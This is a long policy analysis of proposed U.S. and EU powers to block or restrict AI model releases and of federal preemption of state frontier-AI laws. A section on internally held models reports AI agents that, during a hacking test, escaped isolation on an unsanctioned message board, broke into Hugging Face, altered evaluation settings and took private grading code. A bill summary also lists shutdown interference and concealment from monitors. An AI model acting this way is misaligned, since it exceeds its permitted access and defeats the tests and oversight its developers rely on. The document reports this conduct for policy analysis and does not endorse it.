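After the GPT-5.6 release, a White House official insisted that no company needs the administration's permission. OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case, according to Fortune (2026). This is legally correct, because no statute or rule required OpenAI to wait. In practice, however, a company that refuses a request now has to consider that it might receive a letter like Anthropic's. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warned that a voluntary review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. Fear of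 export controls probably narrows those gaps.

Conner's description fits the largest American developers fairly well, though it is based on one forced withdrawal and one requested delay. An ordinary licensing system would also tell applicants what they had to prove and when to expect an answer. Anthropic was told neither in June, and the officials negotiating with it changed their demands.

That discretion makes it hard to rule out favoritism. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Anthropic was fighting the designation in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. The request to OpenAI is some evidence that officials were worried about hacking generally, but Anthropic got an order with criminal penalties rather than a request. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but outsiders can't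 check that without published standards.

### What the Senate draft would add

| Question | Existing powers, as used in June | Senate draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| What must a developer do before release? | Nothing specific to AI safety; the federal review is voluntary | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm |
| Can Commerce demand proof or tests? | By agreement, or as the price of lifting a control | Yes, though accounts differ on whether testing before release is optional |
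| What justifies stopping a model? | A national security concern, with no published test for AI models | A judgment that the model is unsafe, by a standard nobody has reported |
| Whom does a stop affect? | Foreign nationals, and everyone else if the developer can't separate them | Presumably everyone, since the government would block the release itself |
| Can the company go to court? | Only on narrow grounds | Yes |

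The duty of care would make the largest difference before anything goes wrong. In June the government learned about Fable's weakness from Amazon, within three days of the release. Under the draft, the secretary could have asked Anthropic before the release how it had tested its safeguards. Anthropic could have described weeks of testing with the government and outside groups. A developer that had not done such testing would have had to explain why.

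If the senators wrote a clear standard, it would help companies too. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a federal power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. On June 12, Anthropic repeated that it supported such a power under a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". By late July, according to Punchbowl's sources, it was objecting to an ongoing injunction power for Commerce, so its support depended heavily on the details of the power.

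The draft might not cover the June case, which concerned hacking. If it covers only the biological and nuclear threats that Cruz named, the secretary could demand proof that Fable would not help build a biological weapon, but would still need export law to act on a jailbreak like Amazon's.

Commerce would also keep its power to send letters unless the bill removed that power, and nobody has reported that the bill would. The draft would let companies challenge a block in court, where the secretary would have to justify it to a federal judge, but the secretary could avoid most of that scrutiny by using existing law instead. Congress could prevent this by adopting Conner's proposal to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, whatever legal authority it uses.

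## The power to block a release and the role of the courts

Reuters' sources agreed that federal judges would be involved in any attempt to block a model under the Senate draft, but their descriptions fit two designs. In one, the government orders the developer to hold back a model, and the developer must sue to have the order lifted. In the other, the Commerce Department must get an injunction from a judge before it can block a model.

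### The wording behind each design

Rozen's September 11 article supports both readings. It opens with a plan to "involve federal courts if the U.S. government wants to block" a release, which suggests that the government would go to court before a block is in place. Further down, Rozen writes that companies "would be able to challenge that decision in federal court", which suggests that the government would order the block first. Rozen repeated both descriptions on September 14. Stan describes a block that a company could then contest, but that account relies on Reuters and adds no independent evidence.

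Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that Commerce would get "an ongoing injunction power". The word "injunction" suggests the court-first design, though people in Washington sometimes use it loosely. "Ongoing" is harder to interpret. It might mean that Commerce could go to court at any point in a model's life, not only before its launch, or that the power has no expiry date.

All these phrases would be accurate if the government could stop a release for a few days by its own order, then had to ask a judge for more time, but nobody has reported such a plan. Punchbowl's wording leans toward the government having to go to court first, while Reuters' fits either reading about equally well. The difference would be unsurprising if the terms were still under negotiation.

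### If the government orders the block

If the commerce secretary, or whoever held the power, found a model unsafe and blocked its release, the developer could sue but would have to show that the order was unlawful. Unless the bill set a different test, the judge would probably use the one in the Administrative Procedure Act and ask whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judge would check whether officials had considered the relevant evidence and explained their conclusion, but would not have to agree with it to uphold the order.

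This test favors the government on technical questions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. A finding that a model could help someone make a pathogen is such a prediction. The developer would have a better chance arguing about what the law means, because the Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must interpret statutes for themselves.

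A full review could take many months, and the model would stay off the market unless the judge suspended the order. To get a suspension, the developer would normally have to show that it would probably win the case and that waiting would cause it irreparable harm.

A federal judge paused the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic with a preliminary injunction, Axios' *AI+ Government* reports. The designation followed Anthropic's refusal to remove certain guardrails on military use of its technology, according to a March article republished by Senator Warner's office (2026). But that case didn't depend on whether a model could cause an epidemic, and a judge might be much slower to suspend an order based on that risk.

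The government could usually show classified evidence to the judge alone, but the developer would still have some rights. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site. A federal appeals court held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. A developer with the same rights might learn that its model had failed a biology test without learning which questions the model had answered.

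### If Commerce has to persuade a judge

In a court-first design, Commerce would have to sue, normally through the Justice Department, and prove its case. It could ask for a preliminary injunction to keep the model off the market until the trial. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency seeking such an order must meet the same test as anyone else, unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The agency must show that it will probably win, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it and that the order serves the public interest.

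A judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks for it. If the judge does so without hearing the other side, federal rules limit the order to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period without the other side's consent. A hearing on a preliminary injunction might follow within weeks. A trial would take longer, and Commerce would normally have to show at trial that its claims were more likely true than not.

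Unless the bill imposed a waiting period, the developer could release the model at any time before a judge signed an order. A developer that heard the government was preparing a lawsuit could publish the weights the same day. The court-first design would therefore work for open weights only if Commerce had advance notice of releases or there were a short automatic delay.

Secret evidence would also cause Commerce more trouble here. Judges are reluctant to rule against a company based on evidence it can't see, especially when the government is asking for the order. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership without relying on the classified evidence the government had submitted.

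Congress could let company lawyers with security clearances examine classified evidence, and require Commerce to write an unclassified account of the results. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), senators similarly asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on restricting models, with a classified annex if necessary.

### One model in both systems

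Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on March 1 and expects it to earn $10 million a day. On February 20, government testers report that a version without safeguards helped trained biologists complete a step at which they usually fail in making a pathogen. The test questions are classified. The developer replies that its filters block such requests and that much of the advice is published in scientific journals.

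In the order-first design, the secretary forbids the release on February 25. The developer sues on March 2, and the judge rules on April 1 after reading the classified report alone. The judge might have trusted the filters more than the secretary did, but finds the secretary's doubts reasonable and leaves the order in place. By then the developer has lost $310 million in sales. Even if the testers are wrong, the government will probably not have to compensate the developer for any of it.

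In the court-first design, Commerce asks for a restraining order on February 25. If the judge refuses, the model launches on schedule on March 1, and any dangerous help it gives users begins then. If the judge agrees and extends the order once, it lasts until March 25. The testers and the developer's experts appear at a hearing on March 18. If the judge then denies a longer injunction and lifts the restraining order, the model launches 17 days late and the delay costs $170 million.

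The two designs could also produce opposite results from the same evidence. If the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the model gives significant help despite its filters, the judge would probably uphold an order blocking it, because a sensible official could block a model on those odds. Commerce would lose a trial where it had to prove that the model gives such help, because it would need to show that this was more likely than not.

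But Commerce could win that trial too if the law required proof only of an unreasonable *risk*, since a 40% chance that a product will help someone start an epidemic is unreasonable. The definition of "unsafe", which nobody has reported, may therefore matter as much as who has to sue.

### Four powers that lawmakers have already written

The following laws and bills are useful comparisons because each one settles questions that the reports on the Senate draft leave open. There is no report that the senators modeled their blocking power on any of them.

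Section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, passed in 1972, is a working example of the court-first design. It lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission sue over a product that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". The commission can ask for seizure of the product, sue the manufacturer, distributor or retailer, or do both. It doesn't have to wait for an injury, show that the company broke a safety rule, or compare the costs and benefits of the remedy before suing.

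The judge can order whatever temporary or permanent relief is necessary to protect the public, including a recall, a repair or a refund. For an AI model that runs on its developer's computers, a repair might mean improving the filter, as happened to end the June dispute over Fable. Cases under section 12 can also be settled. After the government sued the makers of all-terrain vehicles in 1987, the companies agreed to stop selling three-wheeled models.

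In the imagined case, a commission lawyer might struggle to show that the hazard is "imminent", because making a pathogen takes months and the testers have no evidence that anyone is trying. The word better suits a heater that may catch fire tonight. A hosted AI model is also unlikely to count as a "consumer product", so the section probably gives the government no power over one today.

In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, proposed the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have required the most powerful models to be approved before release. A new Commerce Department office would have reviewed them for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Commerce would not have needed an order or a lawsuit to stop a release, because the developer couldn't launch without the office's approval. A delay would have blocked a release just as a refusal would. The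 bill expired with that Congress in January 2025, but Gold reported in September 2026 that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted certification of new models and a new federal agency.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, chose a different department and a different moment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced on July 23, would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down a model after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

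- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- the model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The response would have to be proportionate, ranging from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance.

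A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't say what test the judges should use. A company that disobeyed the order could be fined up to $20 million a day, twice what the hypothetical model earns, so paying the fine and carrying on would make no business sense.

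But the secretary could not use this power on the imagined model before its launch, because a dangerous test result is not a covered incident and the bill has no category for a model that might help a terrorist but has not yet done so. Descriptions of the bill tend to be broader than its text. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) refers to models "that the government deems too dangerous". In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Congressman Lieu's office, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, described a power to act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the bill, an emergency order requires an incident, and a credible risk matters only when the department writes rules on the shutdown tools companies must maintain.

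The European Union already has an order-first power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 93* (2026) lets it request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Although the article uses the word "request", a provider that ignores a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* accordingly describes it as a power to "require" action.

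Oddly, the article sets a stricter test for requesting measures to reduce a risk than for withdrawal. A request for such measures must follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one on the scale of the whole EU, while a withdrawal needs only to be "necessary and appropriate". WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists withdrawal as a step for serious cases. That is a sensible prediction of how officials will act, and EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, but the article itself does not limit withdrawal to serious cases.

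The European Commission would probably hold long talks with a provider before using its formal powers under the AI Act. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) calls technical dialogues a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. If a provider offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. A provider can ask the EU's courts to annul a measure, but the measure stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

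| Power | Who acts first | What must exist | Is the imagined model available during a dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act, section 12 | The agency sues | An imminent and unreasonable risk | Yes, until a judge orders otherwise |
| Romney's 2024 bill | The developer seeks approval | Approval from a Commerce office | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary gives an order | An incident that has already happened | Yes, unless an incident occurs |
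| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission requests a measure | A measure that is necessary and appropriate | Not after a request for withdrawal, unless a judge suspends it |

Section 12 is the closest of these to what Punchbowl described, because it makes danger itself a reason to go to court. The senators would still have to replace "imminent" with a word that covers a model before anyone has misused it. The House text of the FRONTIER Act defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk in that bill only has to be foreseeable and material, so the term doesn't require an attack to be under way.

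### A model that the company keeps to itself

A power to block releases can't prevent damage that a model does before its release. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to POLITICO, and said it involved two of its most advanced models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

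METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI added, in an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), that on July 19 five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

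The break-in did not involve customers. If the Senate draft covers only releases, the government could have delayed the unreleased model's launch afterward, but OpenAI could have kept running it internally. A court order that addressed the danger would have restricted how OpenAI ran the agents, for example by cutting off their internet access or requiring a person to watch them. The bill would have to cover the use of a model as well as its release to allow such an order.

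The FRONTIER Act would give courts limited power over how large developers use AI models internally. The safety framework it requires of these developers must cover how they decide whether to use a model internally. The attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the reporting system, could ask a court to enforce the framework. But if the framework allowed agents to run with weak isolation, a judge could not use this provision to order stronger isolation, because the company would be following its framework.

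The same bill also forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement covers internal models, and the penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so it would help the government contact the developer of a dangerous model but would not provide a reason to stop the model.

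Lieu and Moran gave the OpenAI break-in as a reason for their bill and said in their press release that the bill addresses it. That is doubtful, because an event counts as a covered incident only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. The homeland security secretary could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment and attacked a real company. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still running, and the bill doesn't define "structured testing". The bill also covers companies that make the technology in question available to others, so it may not apply to the break-in, which involved an unreleased model.

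The press release also cites the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, for which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". But a jailbreak that researchers discover before it hurts anyone doesn't obviously fit any of the four kinds of incident either. The sponsors could fix both problems by lifting the testing exclusion for events that affect outsiders and adding a category for serious weaknesses in a model's safeguards.

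Whatever the wording, a judge could not have acted in time to prevent the first attack, because the government has to learn of an incident before it can ask for an order. The Lieu–Moran bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while the FRONTIER Act normally gives them 72 hours. The shorter deadline is much better suited to agents that can repeat an attack the next day. Lawsuits filed after an attack are slower still. California sued OpenAI on November 16, the Los Angeles Times reported, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

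### Public weights and foreign developers

An order can stop a developer from distributing weights, and a second order might make a platform remove them. Neither would delete the copies that people had already downloaded. If 10,000 people had the weights and 99% of them obeyed a request to delete their copies, 100 people would still have the weights, and any of them could share more copies. The government therefore has to act before open weights are released if it wants to do more than slow the model's spread.

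The Lieu–Moran bill is unexpectedly strong here because it covers companies that operate a model and offer it to others through a hosted service, whether or not they trained it. The homeland security secretary could therefore order a large American cloud company to stop running a downloaded model, if the company had earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act puts no duties on hosts. In practice, neither bill could reach a terrorist running a copy on private computers.

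American officials were already considering limits on Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to an August CNBC interview republished by Congressman Lieu's office. A judge in Washington could order Moonshot to withdraw a model, but might be unable to enforce the order in Beijing. The government would have to act through American companies instead. Congress did this with TikTok by threatening to penalize app stores and hosting companies that kept distributing the app.

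Commerce may not need the Senate draft to block a Chinese model. It has separate powers over technology from foreign adversaries, and in June 2024 it used them to ban sales of antivirus software by Kaspersky, a Russian company. A similar ban could probably keep a Chinese model out of American cloud services and business software. It would work less well against individuals, who can download the model from a server abroad.

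Opponents of blocking American models can also point to foreign competition. Roll Call quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson saying that AI companies "can self-police" and that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. A block on one model is narrower than a moratorium, but Johnson's concern has some force when a foreign model with the same dangerous ability is already free to download. Blocking the American model would then cost its developer sales and protect the public very little. Judges could consider this if the law required them to weigh how much a block would reduce the danger.

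In the Lieu–Moran press release, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, answers the competition argument by saying, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He means that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. This is a good argument for building a shutdown mechanism, but less clearly one for letting the government operate it, since customers care mainly about whether the developer can stop the model.

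### Whether a block restricts free speech

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment protects much of what AI models write, partly because users have a right to receive information. They were not discussing a power to block releases, but if they are right, a block could be a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech in advance. Courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified the restraint.

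Courts have sometimes made an exception for weapons information. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The episode suggests that a judge might block a model that reveals weapons secrets, but that the block would be hard to defend once the same help was available elsewhere.

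Peter Salib rejects the premise of the free-speech argument in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that a model's answers don't communicate anything on the developer's behalf, because the developer neither chooses nor knows what the model will write. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech, but the ruling didn't settle whether AI output in general is protected.

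Even if the First Amendment does apply, the government has an extremely strong interest in preventing epidemics, so the dispute would be about how narrow the order was. A judge could more easily defend an order to filter out advice on pathogens than a ban on a model that also has many harmless uses. But a filter wouldn't be enough for a model with published weights, because users can remove it. Publishing weights also looks more like publishing a document. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though people can read source code, unlike weights. The free-speech objection is therefore probably strongest for open-weight models, for which an early block is also most useful.

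The Supreme Court's ruling in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) may help the senators choose between the two designs. Maryland required cinemas to get a censor's approval before showing a film. The Court held that the censor, not the cinema, had to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected, that any restraint before the court ruled had to be brief, and that the court had to decide promptly. If judges applied this rule to AI models, a long block that Commerce ordered without first going to court would probably fail. A hold of a few days, followed by a case that Commerce had to bring and prove, would be much more likely to survive.

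### Whether officials would use the power politically

An administration could also call a model unsafe because it disliked the developer. Lau and colleagues report that after the June controls, AI policy experts and civil society groups warned that ad hoc executive action could undermine American leadership in AI. In their August letter from Senator Schiff's office, the senators argue that clear standards would strengthen national security because companies and customers would keep their incentives to build and use American models, and the government could still act quickly.

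According to the March article, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic punished the company for keeping guardrails the company considered necessary. An official with the power to block releases could similarly delay a model because its developer refused to loosen its restrictions, which is the reverse of what the bill intends. Since every frontier model has a few safety problems, the official could easily find one to cite.

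Supporters of a blocking power can reply that officials already have ways to hurt a company, and that a statute would at least define the grounds for acting and involve a judge. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, makes a related argument for giving AI safety work to Commerce. Roll Call reports that she wants it done "out in the open where the public can see it", not inside the national security agencies. The courts also offer some protection. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials can't use their regulatory power to coerce others into punishing or suppressing speech they dislike.

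The statute's protection for developers would depend on what officials had to put in writing. A law that let the secretary block any "unsafe" model would give a judge little to check. If the secretary had to name the dangerous ability, describe the test that found it and explain why a filter would not be enough, a judge could compare the order with how Commerce had treated other companies' models. Commerce would have struggled with that comparison in June if Anthropic was right that rival models could find the same vulnerabilities.

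But a judge can only review a dispute that someone brings to court. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation but negotiated over the export controls, while its newest models were offline and it was losing sales every day. Under a court-first law, Commerce would have to file the case itself, so a judge would see its evidence even if the developer preferred to settle. Officials could still avoid court review by asking a company to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6, and never filing a case.

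## Which state laws the draft would override

The Senate draft would block states from enforcing their own laws on "certain risks posed by AI models", according to Rozen. One Senate aide's examples of these risks included someone using an AI system to design nuclear or biological weapons. Reuters did not name any state law that the draft would override.

That example could fit a narrow clause that covers only biological and nuclear weapons, the threats Cruz named, or a broad one that covers every catastrophic risk in the state frontier laws, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Rozen writes that the aide gave "a few examples" but reports only this one, so the clause probably covers more than those two kinds of weapon.

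### Floors and ceilings

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can write a preemption clause that describes the state laws it displaces. Even without one, a state law gives way if a company can't obey both laws, or if the state law seriously obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, for example, and many states require more. A ceiling stops states from requiring more. Congress set a ceiling for medical devices, so where a federal safety requirement applies to a device, states can't impose a different or additional one. If a federal AI law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a state could shorten that to 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling.

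Reuters describes a broader override than an ordinary federal ceiling, which often lets states enforce rules identical to the federal ones. A law that stopped states from enforcing "their own laws" on a subject would block even identical state rules, and only the federal government could act unless the bill gave states a role.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its main duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

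In all three states, a large developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, tests its safeguards, protects its weights and responds to incidents. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the framework to cover models that get around oversight inside the company. The developer chooses its own risk thresholds, and none of the three laws lets an official block a model for being unsafe.

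Illinois goes furthest, because from 2028 an independent auditor must check every year whether a large developer has substantially complied. The maximum fine is $1 million in California, while in New York and Illinois it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Each state's attorney general enforces its law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws' deadlines and penalties.

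| Duty | States | Under a narrow clause | Under a broad clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | All three | Ends only for biological and nuclear risks | Ends |
| Publish a report on each new model | All three | Loses its biological and nuclear risk summaries | Loses all its risk summaries; basic facts such as the release date might stay |
| Report critical safety incidents | California within 15 days; New York and Illinois within 72 hours | Mostly survives | Ends |
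| Hire an outside auditor every year | Illinois | Survives, with less to check | Ends |
| Register with the state | New York and Illinois | Survives | Depends on the wording |
| Protect employees who report dangers | California and Illinois | Mostly survives | Depends on the wording |

A narrow clause would change little in practice, because the state laws do not set separate duties for each type of danger. A developer could leave biology and nuclear weapons out of its framework but would still have to publish the rest. Most reportable incidents involve stolen weights, loss of control or deception rather than a particular weapon. Developers and states would still dispute some cases. If a model helped someone hack a nuclear power station, its developer could argue that this was a nuclear threat outside the state's authority, while the state could argue that it was a cyberattack.

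A broad preemption clause would override most of these laws' provisions. It could also leave the public with less information than it has now, since nobody has reported that the Senate draft would make developers publish their frameworks. A company might prove its precautions to the commerce secretary without outside researchers seeing the evidence.

### From the 2025 moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

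In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The moratorium set no federal safety standard in their place. Cruz championed a Senate version that used federal broadband money to pressure states. After a compromise between Cruz and Blackburn collapsed, the Senate, including Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar, voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin is weak evidence of how senators would vote on the 2026 draft, because they were rejecting preemption without a federal safety law, and some supporters of the moratorium joined the majority once its defeat was clear.

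Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing White House advisers to recommend a federal law overriding state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress.

The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes a document from Trahan's office that listed the affected laws, including a California law on disclosing training data, part of another on watermarking, and the frontier safety laws of all three states.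 The document called the frontier laws "federalized", a category that does not appear in the draft.

The three-year limit did not survive into the FRONTIER Act, whose preemption clause has no expiry date but covers fewer subjects. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, states may not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all related to catastrophic risk or safety incidents:

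- telling the government or the public about risks, tests and precautions
- audits and other outside checks
- reporting incidents to the government

California's training-data and watermarking laws would probably survive because they don't address catastrophic risk. The clause also spares laws that apply to businesses generally, rules protecting minors, and states' decisions about their own use of AI. Because the clause covers only those three areas, California could arguably pass a duty of reasonable care like the one in SB 1047, without that bill's audits and disclosures. The Senate draft would create a federal duty of care, so its clause would more likely override a state one.

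The bill doesn't define "new". If the word means obligations that a state adds after the federal law passes, all three frontier laws would stay in force. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, states could keep enforcing requirements that match federal law. The sponsors probably meant neither, since the clause bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* also quotes the sponsors' summary, which promises uniform standards in place of a patchwork. A court would have to decide what "new" means, but the Senate negotiators could avoid that by naming the laws they want to displace.

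The clause also protects anyone who builds an AI model, even though the bill's federal duties apply only to models above the computing threshold. The House bill would place no duties on the small firm in the earlier example, yet it would stop California from requiring that firm to disclose catastrophic risks or report incidents.

The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal duties, because nothing in it postpones the preemption clause, while large developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, and displaced SB 53, California's framework duty would end that day, and the federal one might not begin until March 1, 2028. Commerce would have until August 28, 2027, to set up the incident-reporting system. Congress could close the gap by adding a sentence that kept each state duty in force until its federal replacement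 began.

In return, the House bill would let a state attorney general who joined the federal reporting system sue a developer for daily fines, which can add up to far more than SB 53 allows. But if the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to pause until the federal one ended. No similar role for states has been reported in the Senate draft.

### Whether California could still sue OpenAI

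California's November 16 lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of the two clauses. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report, Bonta was monitoring AI companies' compliance with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. None of these is specific to frontier models.

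A narrow clause would not affect the lawsuit, whichever laws California relied on, because the case is about the agents breaking into a company's computers and does not involve biological or nuclear weapons.

A broad preemption clause would end any claim under SB 53, such as a claim that OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework. Whether the other claims in the case survived would depend on the clause's exact wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed a negligence suit over a boat motor, even though Congress had barred states from enforcing their own boat safety "law or regulation". In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a ban on state "requirements" for medical devices blocked a negligence suit over a catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The House bill uses the word "requirement" but exempts general laws that don't target AI developers, so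 a consumer protection claim would probably survive it. If the senators copied the word "requirement" but left out the exemption, OpenAI would have a much better defense.

States can bring a large case under general laws. Florida is not one of the three states with a frontier law, but it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1 over the dangers of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims for deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

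Even an exception for general laws might not protect every future lawsuit. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a car without an airbag, even though the federal statute generally preserved such suits. The Court reasoned that federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. An AI developer could similarly argue that the commerce secretary had accepted its precautions as reasonable, and that a state jury should not overrule that decision. The argument would be weak if the secretary had never asked for proof.

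Congress would also have to deal with lawsuits already under way. Courts usually presume that a new statute doesn't change the legal consequences of past conduct, which would help California recover penalties for July's break-in. The new law would be more likely to override an order controlling how OpenAI runs its agents in future. Congress can also end pending cases, as it did in 2005 when it told courts to dismiss many lawsuits against gun makers.

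### One national rule or a federal floor

State laws on frontier safety hardly conflict, although companies and the Trump administration have long argued that conflicting state laws slow AI development. Latham & Watkins advise developers that compliance programs built for California and New York should need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from Illinois's audit requirement. A developer could meet all three states' deadlines by reporting an incident within 72 hours. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework".

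The largest companies seem able to tolerate these state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill in May, as Axios reported, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane described the spread of similar state laws as "reverse federalism". Their support weakens the claim that these laws are an intolerable burden, though it doesn't prove that the laws are good, since a big company may welcome rules it already follows. The patchwork argument would be stronger if states made incompatible demands, for example if one required developers to publish test results that another required them to keep secret.

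A better argument for a national rule is that only the federal government can do some of the work. State officials generally can't see the classified information needed to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons. A developer also can't easily release a model in 49 states but not the fiftieth, so one state's rules may bind people elsewhere who had no vote in electing its legislature.

The FRONTIER Act also pairs preemption with a power that the three state laws lack. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Federal officials could not use other laws to stop a model because of such a risk. If the secretary would use this power, people who care mainly about preventing a catastrophe might reasonably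 accept weaker state laws in exchange for it.

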